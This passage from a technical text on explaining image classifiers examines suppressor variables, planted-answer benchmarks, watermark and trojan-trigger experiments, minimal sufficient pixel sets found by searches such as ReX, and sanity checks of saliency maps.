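For three of the four ImageNet networks, H-Sets outperforms pixel scores and segmentation makes little difference. For the fourth, and for three of the four bird networks, H-Sets without segmentation falls below plain Integrated Gradients, so its advantage there depends on SAM. Starting the search from random pixels lowered the values on the bird photographs to between 0.49 and 0.57, even with SAM. H-Sets therefore depends on both the baseline of Integrated Gradients and the boundaries drawn by a segmentation program that uses no information from the classifier. It also takes 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with a quarter of a second or less for Integrated Gradients.

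The user must still choose a maximum set size, and ROAD values are little help in choosing it. With MobileNetV3 on ImageNet, the ROAD value was 0.42 for sets of up to 250 members and 0.37 for sets of up to 5,000. Mehrotra and colleagues chose 2,000 because the maps looked coherent and the computation stayed manageable.

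## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers have no true explanations of ordinary networks to compare attribution scores with, so they create tests in which they know the right answer. They either generate images, choosing which pixels indicate the class, or build a network in which they know which pixels can affect the output. Then they check whether the scores pick out those pixels. Most methods do badly on these tests, but whether some of the results count as failures depends on what a score is supposed to measure. This is easiest to see with only two inputs.

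### A sensor that records only noise

Stefan Haufe and colleagues gave the standard example in 2014, in a paper on interpreting the weights of linear models of brain activity. Let $y$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. One sensor records both and the other records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then outputs

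$$w_1 y + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

This equals $y$ for every disturbance only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The best model subtracts the second sensor from the first, so both get weights of the same size, although the second sensor alone contains no information about $y$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

The weight of a suppressor can be as large as we like. If the second sensor picks up the disturbance at a tenth of its strength, so that $x_2 = 0.1d$, its weight becomes $-10$. If it instead adds some noise $e$ of its own, so that $x_2 = d + e$, the best weight for a given $w_1$ is

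$$w_2 = -w_1\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the two kinds of noise. The weight shrinks as the sensor gets noisier, but it stays above zero in size as long as the sensors share a disturbance.

Attribution scores reflect these weights. For $y = 1$ and $d = 3$, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the original model outputs $4 - 3 = 1$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give the sensors scores of 4 and $-3$. A heatmap of absolute values would show both sensors as bright.

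Photographs probably contain many suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of parts of the background that show the overall lighting. A model can use them to correct the object's brightness and recognise it more reliably, even if the lighting doesn't depend on the class.

Haufe's group proposed replacing each weight in a linear model with the covariance between its sensor and the model's output. In the example, this gives the variance of $y$ for the first sensor and zero for the second. But the method needs many examples in which the sensor keeps the same meaning, and the meaning of a pixel location changes from one ordinary photograph to the next.

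### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the score of $-3$ is a mistake depends on what we want to learn from it. Someone who wants to know how the model works could reasonably accept it, because setting the second sensor to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, and a score of zero would hide this dependence. Someone who wants to know where the information about $y$ is should accept only a score of zero. People often describe the first kind of score as true to the model and the second as true to the data.

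Clark, Wilming and Haufe define importance by the data. They require an important input to be associated with the target, either statistically or by construction. The defence of attribution is that it is meant to describe the model, and a model can depend on things that carry no information about the class, even things absent from its training images. A network trained without watermarks hasn't learned to ignore them, so a watermark in a new photograph may well change its output. A map that highlights the watermark would then describe the network correctly.

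I don't think an experiment can settle which standard is correct, since they answer different questions.

A developer looking for shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the class in the training data only by accident, could mistake a lighting correction for a fault and make the model worse by removing it. But an engineer who wants to know what will happen when the lighting changes needs to know about the suppressor. Tests that delete high-scoring pixels and measure the damage follow the model standard, because deleting a suppressor also does damage.

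Most planted-answer experiments judge scores by the data standard. When an attribution method fails one of them, the failure is evidence that the method misdescribes the model only if separate evidence shows that the model does not depend on the highlighted pixels.

### Shapes on a noisy background

XAI-TRIS carries the suppressor problem over to images and nonlinear models. For each task, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. They combined background noise with tetrominoes, figures made of four squares, in the shape of a T or an L. There were four tasks:

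- a T near the top left marks one class, and an L near the bottom right marks the other;
- the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it;
- the T or L appears at a random place and in a random orientation;
- every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

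The background was independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a model can use pixels just outside the shape to estimate the background underneath it. Consistent with this, a linear model on the first task reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shape had a smaller weight in the smoothed images (0.02 against 0.03).

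Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. Their measures included the share of the total score that fell on the shapes and how far the scores would have to move to coincide with the shapes. Smoothed backgrounds gave worse results in most cases, and no method was best throughout. On the third and fourth tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours and does not use the model.

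By the model standard, the worse results on smoothed backgrounds may not be errors, because a model that gets every image right by comparing the shape with its surroundings does use the surroundings. The comparison between backgrounds is also flawed, as the worse results may come partly from fainter shapes. Clark and colleagues set the strength of the shape separately for each background so that the models would reach 80% accuracy, which made the shape weaker on smoothed noise in three of the four tasks. In the second task, its weight fell from 0.64 to 0.04. The Laplace result still holds as practical advice, since somebody who only wants to find the shape can do it better without the model.

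The fourth task also exposes a problem with the data standard. A pixel in the T is lighter half the time and darker half the time in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about the class. It is useful only in combination with the L, like the noise sensor with the other sensor. Clark and colleagues count the T as important because they built the task around it. A statistical test of single pixels would have classed it as irrelevant, and an ordinary photograph isn't built around known features that could be used to correct the test.

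Two of the 16 methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, build on the covariance idea. They did well on the first task and were the best on the fourth, where both shapes stay in place. They did worse when the shape moved around, because the same pixel location then shows different parts of the shape in different images.

### A digit and an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes a test that includes a check on the model. Each image in the paper's BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same in every image.

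Their networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, but the gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in that block to zero, the prediction stayed the same for almost every image, so the block did not decide the prediction. If a gradient map is meant to show what led to the decision, highlighting the block is therefore an error, and it cannot be defended by saying that the model relied on the block. The gradient may still be correct in a narrower sense, since slight changes in the block could move the logit without changing the label.

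Shah and colleagues suspected that the map was highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top, and the gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version of the data shows how it can arise. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and all the others are zero. The model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever number holds the signal, so it shows where a signal would matter but not where the signal is in a given input.

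A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it cannot show where the signal is in a particular one. A nonlinear network could in principle do better. But Shah and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind with a little noise, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have a gradient that is equally large in every place that could hold the signal. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way in their experiments.

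Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the simplified example, because only the signal is nonzero. It may not work on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines and so also has nonzero pixels. When networks were trained adversarially, on images altered to cause errors, their gradients highlighted only the digit. The problem therefore applies to gradients of ordinarily trained networks, not to gradients in general.

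### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a watermark in real photographs to test whether a high score for the watermark means that a network has learned to rely on it. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. The watermark, a light, translucent logo with some text, covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels.

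They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the watermark, so it helps to predict the class. In the balanced version half of each class carries it, which makes it uninformative. The last version has no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five ways of splitting the data and five random starting points, and tested them on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC in percent, the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat as a likely dog:

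| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Watermark-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Balanced | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| Watermark-free | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

For comparison, a rule that reports "dog" whenever there is a watermark would score 80 on the confounded test and 50 on the balanced one. The networks trained on confounded data lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned to use it. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three tests.

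Clark and colleagues then took each test photograph with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods. Integrated Gradients was one. Deconvolution passes the output back through the network and discards negative values on the way, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. The other two, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area,

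$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

where $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image and $|a_i|$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the colours. A value of 2 means that the watermark pixels score twice the average for the image. These are the mean values for the dog photographs, with the training data in the column headings:

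| Method | Confounded | Balanced | Watermark-free | Same photographs without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01 to 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04 to 1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04 to 1.19 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97 to 1.15 |
| Laplace filter (no model) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

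Adding the watermark raises the values everywhere, and the edge filter produces a similar increase without any network. Clark and colleagues measured the effect of each factor with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that the factor accounts for. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced accounted for only 2% or 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

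The 3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. When they are included, the training data account for 8% to 31% of the variation. But this larger effect makes it harder to use the scores to find shortcuts, because the watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

Those high scores for the watermark may be accurate, because the watermark-free networks do respond to it. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the photographs carried a watermark, and to 84.7 when it was mostly on photographs of dogs. The watermark probably shifts their output somewhat towards "cat".

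The small difference in RIW between confounded and balanced training is harder to defend. The networks from confounded training depend on the watermark so heavily that their AUROC drops by 13 points without the association, while those from balanced training perform the same with or without it. Yet the RIW values of the two groups differ by only 0.15 to 0.32. The impossibility theorem showed that models with different behaviour can share a score, and ordinary training comes close to producing such a case here.

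A possible defence is that a network trained on balanced data may use some watermark pixels to cancel the effect of others, as the linear model does with its noise sensor. RIW adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count as importance. A test of this defence would measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added to a photograph. The AUROC is only indirect evidence of that change. Even if the defence is right, a developer can't use a high score to tell a shortcut from a harmless correction.

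### Brightness and the meaning of zero

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. The pictures were unchanged, and networks trained on the new numbers performed almost exactly as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area lower scores when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did too, except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still tended to give the watermark higher scores.

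With a baseline of zero, inverting the pixel values changes the reference from black to white. In a linear model, a pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight $g$ scores $0.9g$ before the inversion. Afterwards it scores $-0.1g$, even though the model, adjusted for the inverted values, gives the same output for every picture.

Appealing to the model doesn't justify the scores here, because the model processes the picture the same way before and after. The scores are correct as comparisons with black or white, but a reader who takes them to show how much the network relies on the watermark will reach opposite conclusions. Clark and colleagues attribute the high scores to salience, meaning brightness or sharp contrast in the test image. Distance from the baseline seems a more exact description for the methods whose scores reversed, while edges are the more likely cause for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

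In a companion experiment, Clark and colleagues described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, then changed the lightness of whole images. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, and in the baseline version they left the lightness at a common standard. Networks trained on the confounded version reached an AUROC of 96.8, which fell to 64.3 on balanced test images, so lightness was an even stronger shortcut than the watermark.

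This time Clark and colleagues used a colour channel across the whole image as the unit of explanation, and measured how much of the total score went to lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, lightness received a larger share in brighter images and a smaller share in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. A darkened image is as good a clue to "animal" as a lightened one is to "vehicle", so a score that tracked the shortcut should have risen in both cases. Deconvolution's scores for lightness did rise for both kinds of image in the confounded networks, and did not change noticeably in the other networks. For the remaining methods, pooling scores over a larger unit did not remove the dependence on brightness.

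### The source tag on the horses

These results bear on the best-known success of attribution. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the training set. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the tag, and many people have since cited the case as proof that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned.

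In the 2026 experiment, heatmaps highlighted a watermark for three kinds of network: those that had learned to rely on it, those for which it was uninformative, and those trained without watermarks. The highlighted tag was therefore a reason to investigate the horse classifier, but only weak evidence that the classifier used the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer reported a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it reported one. This evidence doesn't depend on the heatmap, so the discovery stands, although there is now less support for the idea that the heatmap alone could have established it.

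Salience may explain other successes too. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the tissue around them, so a method that favours conspicuous structures will tend to find them whatever the model does. The same worry applies to tests with artificial lesions. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses brain scans with such lesions, along with the tetromino images, to evaluate attribution in the presence of suppressors. Clark and colleagues call for new tests in which the informative parts of an image blend into their surroundings.

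### Pixels that cannot affect the output

Researchers can avoid the dispute over standards by controlling the network's connections. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. In an earlier form of this test, a network processes the whole grid, and a good map for one class should put its positive scores in the cell that shows that class. But if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may actually use features of one as evidence for the other.

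Rao and colleagues therefore cut the connections between cells. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own output, so nothing in the other three cells could influence that output. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. Any nonzero score in the bottom right cell for the top left output is then wrong about how the model computed that output.

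Grad-CAM highlights both photographs of the class, although only one can affect the output. This happens because it weights each channel in a late layer by its average gradient and adds the channels together, applying the same weights at every position. RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the results, gave noisy maps for about half the image grids. Gradients and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect, as was occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the change in output.

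This test is fairly easy for a gradient method to pass, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. In an ordinary network, nearly every pixel has some path to the output. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't judge the scores within a cell, which are the scores at issue in the argument about single pixels.

On the connected grids, the gradient methods looked much worse. Their positive pixel scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Blurring the maps improved the results. On the VGG11 network, with images 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients smoothed with a filter 257 pixels wide put more of its positive scores in the correct cell than Grad-CAM did. Positive and negative scores for neighbouring pixels seem to cancel, leaving information about the region.

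The cancellation isn't guaranteed. Smoothing also improved maps of gradient times pixel value on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring makes the signs of the contributions nearly random. If so, whether pixel scores sum to a sensible regional score depends partly on a design choice that has little to do with the image.

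### Triggers planted in a network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained trojans into a network so that the right answer was known. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen output when a trigger appears. To implant one, they pasted a small picture into about one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. A smiley emoji then made the network report a bullfrog 95.8% of the time, and a clownfish made it report an albatross 93.3% of the time. Two other triggers worked only on images of a particular class: a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan, and a strawberry made it label a red wolf as a goose.

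They then ran 16 attribution tools on 100 images with triggers and measured how well each tool's map correlated with the trigger's location. This is easier than debugging usually is, because the developer already has images that contain the problem. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector on both networks they tested. Plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that remove or shuffle inputs did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the other ten tools, including Integrated Gradients, did not.

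Appealing to the model helps little here. A picture that changes the label more than nine times in ten is important to the network by either standard. But the network may rely on only part of it, such as the emoji's eyes, and a map that marks just that part gets a lower correlation. Broad, even patches also tend to raise the correlation, which probably helps occlusion because it covers many neighbouring pixels at once. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion can miss features much smaller or larger than its window, and sets of features that work together.

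## How many pixels a decision uses

An image classifier receives every pixel of a photograph each time it runs, and people often conclude that it uses every pixel for every decision. But many classifiers also give the same label when most of the photograph is blank, which suggests that they use only a small part of it. Both claims can be true of the same network, because "use" can mean at least four things:

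- connection: the model computes its output from the pixel, so changing the pixel could change the output for at least some images;
- sensitivity: a small change to the pixel changes the output for this image;
- necessity: the decision changes if we blank out this pixel and leave the others alone;
- sufficiency: the pixel belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

A set of pixels is sufficient if the model makes the same decision when all other pixels are blank, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The model outputs a score, and the decision is the label that follows from that score.

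A small cat detector shows how far these meanings come apart. Suppose that it receives four brightness values. Pixels 1 and 2 each show an ear, pixel 3 shows a whisker and pixel 4 shows the background. The detector computes

$$F = \min\big(x_3, \max(x_1, x_2)\big) + 0.01\,x_4$$

and reports a cat if $F$ exceeds 0.5. For the image $(0.9, 0.8, 1, 1)$ the output is 0.91. With black as the filler for blank pixels, the four meanings give these answers:

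| | Pixel 1 (ear) | Pixel 2 (ear) | Pixel 3 (whisker) | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity | yes | no | no | yes |
| Necessity | no | no | yes | no |
| Sufficiency | yes | yes | yes | no |

The minimal sufficient sets of pixels are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All four pixels are connected to the output, but no two have the same column. The whisker, pixel 3, is the only pixel necessary for the decision, yet a gradient map would give it a score of zero.

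### What the architecture settles

In standard networks, nearly every pixel is connected to the output, since both convolutional networks and vision transformers process the whole image. But software often crops a photograph to its centre before passing it on, so the model never receives the margins. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time across a 224-pixel row, with no padding, never reaches the last pixel. A few classifiers discard parts of the image on purpose.

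But an untrained network with random weights has the same connections. Saying that a model uses all its inputs in this sense describes its architecture, but not what it learned or how it reached a particular decision.

The day-and-night model, which reports "day" if the average brightness exceeds 120, is an extreme case. Suppose that every pixel of a photograph has brightness 200. The average depends on all 50,176 pixels, but replacing any one of them doesn't change the decision. With a black filler, any 30,106 pixels form a minimal sufficient set. With a filler of brightness 100, any 10,036 pixels do, and with a filler of 121 the model reports "day" with no original pixels at all. The number of pixels a decision needs therefore depends partly on the filler.

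### Removing pixels and training again

A fall in accuracy after researchers blank out pixels may only mean that the network performs poorly on images with missing parts. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to rule this out in their 2019 paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the ranking was good, this network should do much worse than one trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced at random.

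With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a newly trained network still classified over 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against about 77% with all the pixels. Without retraining, accuracy fell below 1%. Removing the pixels that plain gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the squared values or the variance of many noisy gradient maps did better, as removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy more than random removal did.

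Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, found even smaller losses from uninformed removal. They trained classifiers on images reduced to an evenly spaced grid of pixels. Removing 50% to 80% of the pixels this way lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points on four collections of photographs. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that such a grid works much like a smaller copy of the picture.

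Without retraining, networks also differ in how well they classify images with parts removed. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li) cites an earlier experiment that randomly removed half of the image regions. A small vision transformer kept 70% accuracy on ImageNet, while ResNet50, a convolutional network, fell to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

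Retraining shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for some network to learn the task, but not how many pixels the original network used for a particular decision. The original network may have relied heavily on pixels that the retrained network doesn't need. The shape of the removed area can also carry information. If an attribution method removes the outline of a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole, and its accuracy will understate how much the removed pixels mattered.

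### Small sets that people cannot recognise

Brandon Carter and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for an unmodified network to classify an image. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), they found that CIFAR-10 classifiers could give confident, correct labels from about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 50 of the 1,024 in each image. People could not make out an object in those pixels. On ImageNet, some of the sets lay mostly along the border or in the background.

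The underlying method, backward selection, starts with the whole image and repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence passes a chosen threshold. Trying every remaining pixel at every step would take about 1.26 billion runs of the model for a 224 by 224 image, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose pixels in batches.

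They also trained new classifiers on only the 5% sets. On test images reduced in the same way, these did almost as well as ordinary classifiers do on whole images. Carter and colleagues took this to mean that the sets contain patterns that predict the class in these datasets. That is plausible, but the pixels were selected using the first network to support its own label, so their arrangement could pass that label on to the second network. The finding that 5% of the pixels can preserve the first network's decision doesn't depend on this experiment.

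The finding shows that a network can label an image confidently without anything a person would recognise as the object. It doesn't show that the network ignores the other 95% of pixels when they are present, because a set of pixels can be sufficient on its own even if the network normally combines it with a lot of other evidence.

### How a search for a sufficient set works

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a search called ReX, which needs only the model's outputs. It ranks pixels by a quantity called responsibility. A pixel is a cause of the decision if there is some set of other pixels, the witness, with two properties: blanking out the witness or any part of it leaves the decision unchanged, and blanking out the pixel as well changes it. If the smallest witness contains $k$ pixels, the responsibility of the pixel is

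$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a pixel that is not a cause gets zero. In the cat detector, the whisker has responsibility 1 because the decision fails without it. Each ear has responsibility 1/2, since it becomes decisive only once the other ear is blank, and the background has zero. In the uniformly bright photograph with a black filler, every pixel has responsibility 1/20,071.

Computing these numbers exactly means checking a vast number of pixel combinations. Chockler and colleagues show that deciding whether a pixel is a cause is NP-complete, and that finding an exact minimal set is at least as hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method. ReX approximates the answer in five steps:

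1. It divides the image at random into four parts and runs the model with each combination of parts blanked out.
2. It works out the responsibility of each part from the combinations that keep the label.
3. It splits the parts that matter into four again and repeats the test. If a combination needs two parts, it keeps one intact while it splits the other. It stops when a part has fewer than ten pixels, or when all the parts in a division have the same responsibility.
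4. It starts again from a new random division, by default 20 times in all, and spreads each part's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
5. It begins with a blank image and restores pixels from the highest rank downwards until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The last step guarantees that the set is sufficient for the chosen filler, but it may not be minimal, because a pixel restored early can later prove unnecessary. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, the sets covered about 5% of the image on average. One set for a ladybug covered 0.03%, which would be about 15 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

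ReX treats pixels as causally independent of one another, even though an ear in a photograph makes an eye nearby very likely. Chockler and colleagues defend this by arguing that covering a cat's ear, as when somebody steps in front of the camera, doesn't change the pixels that show its eye. Their argument is a good reason to think that blanking out pixels is a well-defined operation, but it doesn't show that a network processes a few fragments on a flat background the way it processes a photograph.

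### Several answers for one image

The cat detector has two minimal sufficient sets, and real networks often have several too. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found one set around the rear tyre and a separate one made up of the front tyre and a sliver of the rear. For a photograph of a starfish, it found four. Each set is enough to produce the decision, so "the pixels that caused the decision" could refer to any of them, and calling only one of them the cause would be arbitrary.

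Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a complete account would list every minimal sufficient set. Her example is a text model that outputs 0.7 if a film review contains "nice" and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, the only minimal sufficient set is "nice", since "good" alone would give a different output. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because they also count the effect "good" would have if "nice" were absent. Both explanations are correct, but a reader can't derive either one from the other.

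Listing every set is hardly possible for a photograph. In the bright photograph above, any 30,106 pixels qualify. Carter's method can return several sets, but they can't share pixels. In the cat detector, it would find one ear and the whisker, remove both, and then miss the set containing the other ear, because that set also needs the whisker.

A common test of saliency maps deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and counts a quick fall in the class score as a success. This test can mislead when several sets of pixels each support the same class. If four sets each support "starfish", a map that correctly marks all four may do badly, because the class score can stay high until the deletion has damaged every set. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion score, which reflects a quick fall, doesn't necessarily indicate a good explanation.

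Jiang and colleagues examined how networks combine such sets. They divided each image into a coarse grid, usually seven by seven patches, and searched for the smallest combinations that kept at least 90% of the class probability for the full image. Then they deleted patches from each combination one at a time to see how fast the probability fell. It tended to fall gradually in vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. Older convolutional networks were more disjunctive, meaning that they needed fewer patches for a confident label but accepted many different combinations.

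They traced much of the difference to how the networks rescale values between layers, and less of it to the choice between convolution and attention. Batch normalisation produced the disjunctive pattern. In one photograph of a harvester, three small combinations of patches each gave the label a higher probability than the whole image did, up to 135% of the whole-image value. The rest of the picture must have counted against the label, so adding pixels to a sufficient set doesn't always preserve the decision.

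### Different networks keep different pixels

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers came from five families, with three models in each. EVA and ViT are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional. The accuracy figures are for the 500 photographs with known labels:

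| Family | Average share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% | 89.0% to 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% | 88.0% to 89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% | 87.2% to 90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4% to 14.4% | 82.8% to 84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% | 80.0% to 84.0% |

Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. For pairs of the best models from the five families, the average ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. These values are low partly because the sets differ in size. EVA and Inception scored 0.14, but they would score only about 0.4 even if EVA's set always lay entirely inside Inception's. Two randomly placed sets of those sizes would score a little under 0.1. EVA and ConvNeXt have sets of similar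 size, and their overlap of 0.29 is well above chance but far from agreement.

Some of the disagreement between models may come from the search. Kelly and colleagues used the same random seed for every model, so each search started with the same divisions. But the ranking depends on those divisions, so it would help to know how much the results of two searches on one model overlap when the seeds differ. When an image has several sufficient sets, two models may also accept the same sets but rank them differently.

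Models can also use similar regions and reach different decisions. For a photograph labelled "home theater", a ConvNeXt model and an EVA model kept almost the same region, but one classified it as a television and the other as a home theater. Pixel sets were slightly larger for wrong labels than for correct ones, by about 2.6% of the image after Kelly and colleagues adjusted for differences between models. They suggest using larger sets as a warning sign, although such a small average difference would be a weak guide to any single photograph.

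They also conclude that large models "utilize very little of the available input" and call them myopic. I don't think the experiment supports this. ReX fills the blank area with zeros, so nearly every image it tests is unlike the training data. A network that handles such images well will keep its label when given only a few pixels, however it uses the others when they are present. Kelly and colleagues say that the size of a set seems to indicate how well a model handles these altered images, and that the set need not contain all the relevant information. On that reading, EVA's 5% is evidence of robustness to blanking and doesn't measure how much of an intact photograph contributes to the score.

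ConvNeXt needs few pixels in this study but relatively many patches in that of Jiang and colleagues, probably in large part because the two studies define sufficiency differently. ReX only requires the original label to come first, while Jiang and colleagues require 90% of the original probability. Suppose a network gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 for the full image and 0.5 for a small part of it, with every other class below 0.1. The small part is sufficient for ReX, but the other definition requires a probability of at least 0.81 and so needs more patches. A network whose confidence declines gradually as more of the image is hidden will therefore seem to need much less of the image by ReX's definition than by the other.

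Kelly and colleagues object that keeping 90% of a low probability doesn't guarantee that the class still comes first. Requiring the class to come first has a weakness too, because a label can come first among 1,000 classes with a very low probability. They acknowledge that some of their sets have this problem.

### Maps for networks with random weights

An untrained network is also connected to every pixel, so a map meant to explain a trained network should change when the training is undone. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the new maps with the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly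 changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Jiang and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that most gradient-based methods are independent of the model's predictions, because plain gradients passed the test. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld questioned the test itself in 2021, arguing that its outcome depends partly on the task. If the object is the only structure in the image, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, so their similarity doesn't prove that the method ignores the model.

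In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues objected that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. Strong responses in those layers tend to stay influential when the upper layers are random, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that a method would pass the test perfectly if it returned a new random pattern for every set of weights. Failing the test is a reason for suspicion, especially if the map keeps its shape after every layer is randomised, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

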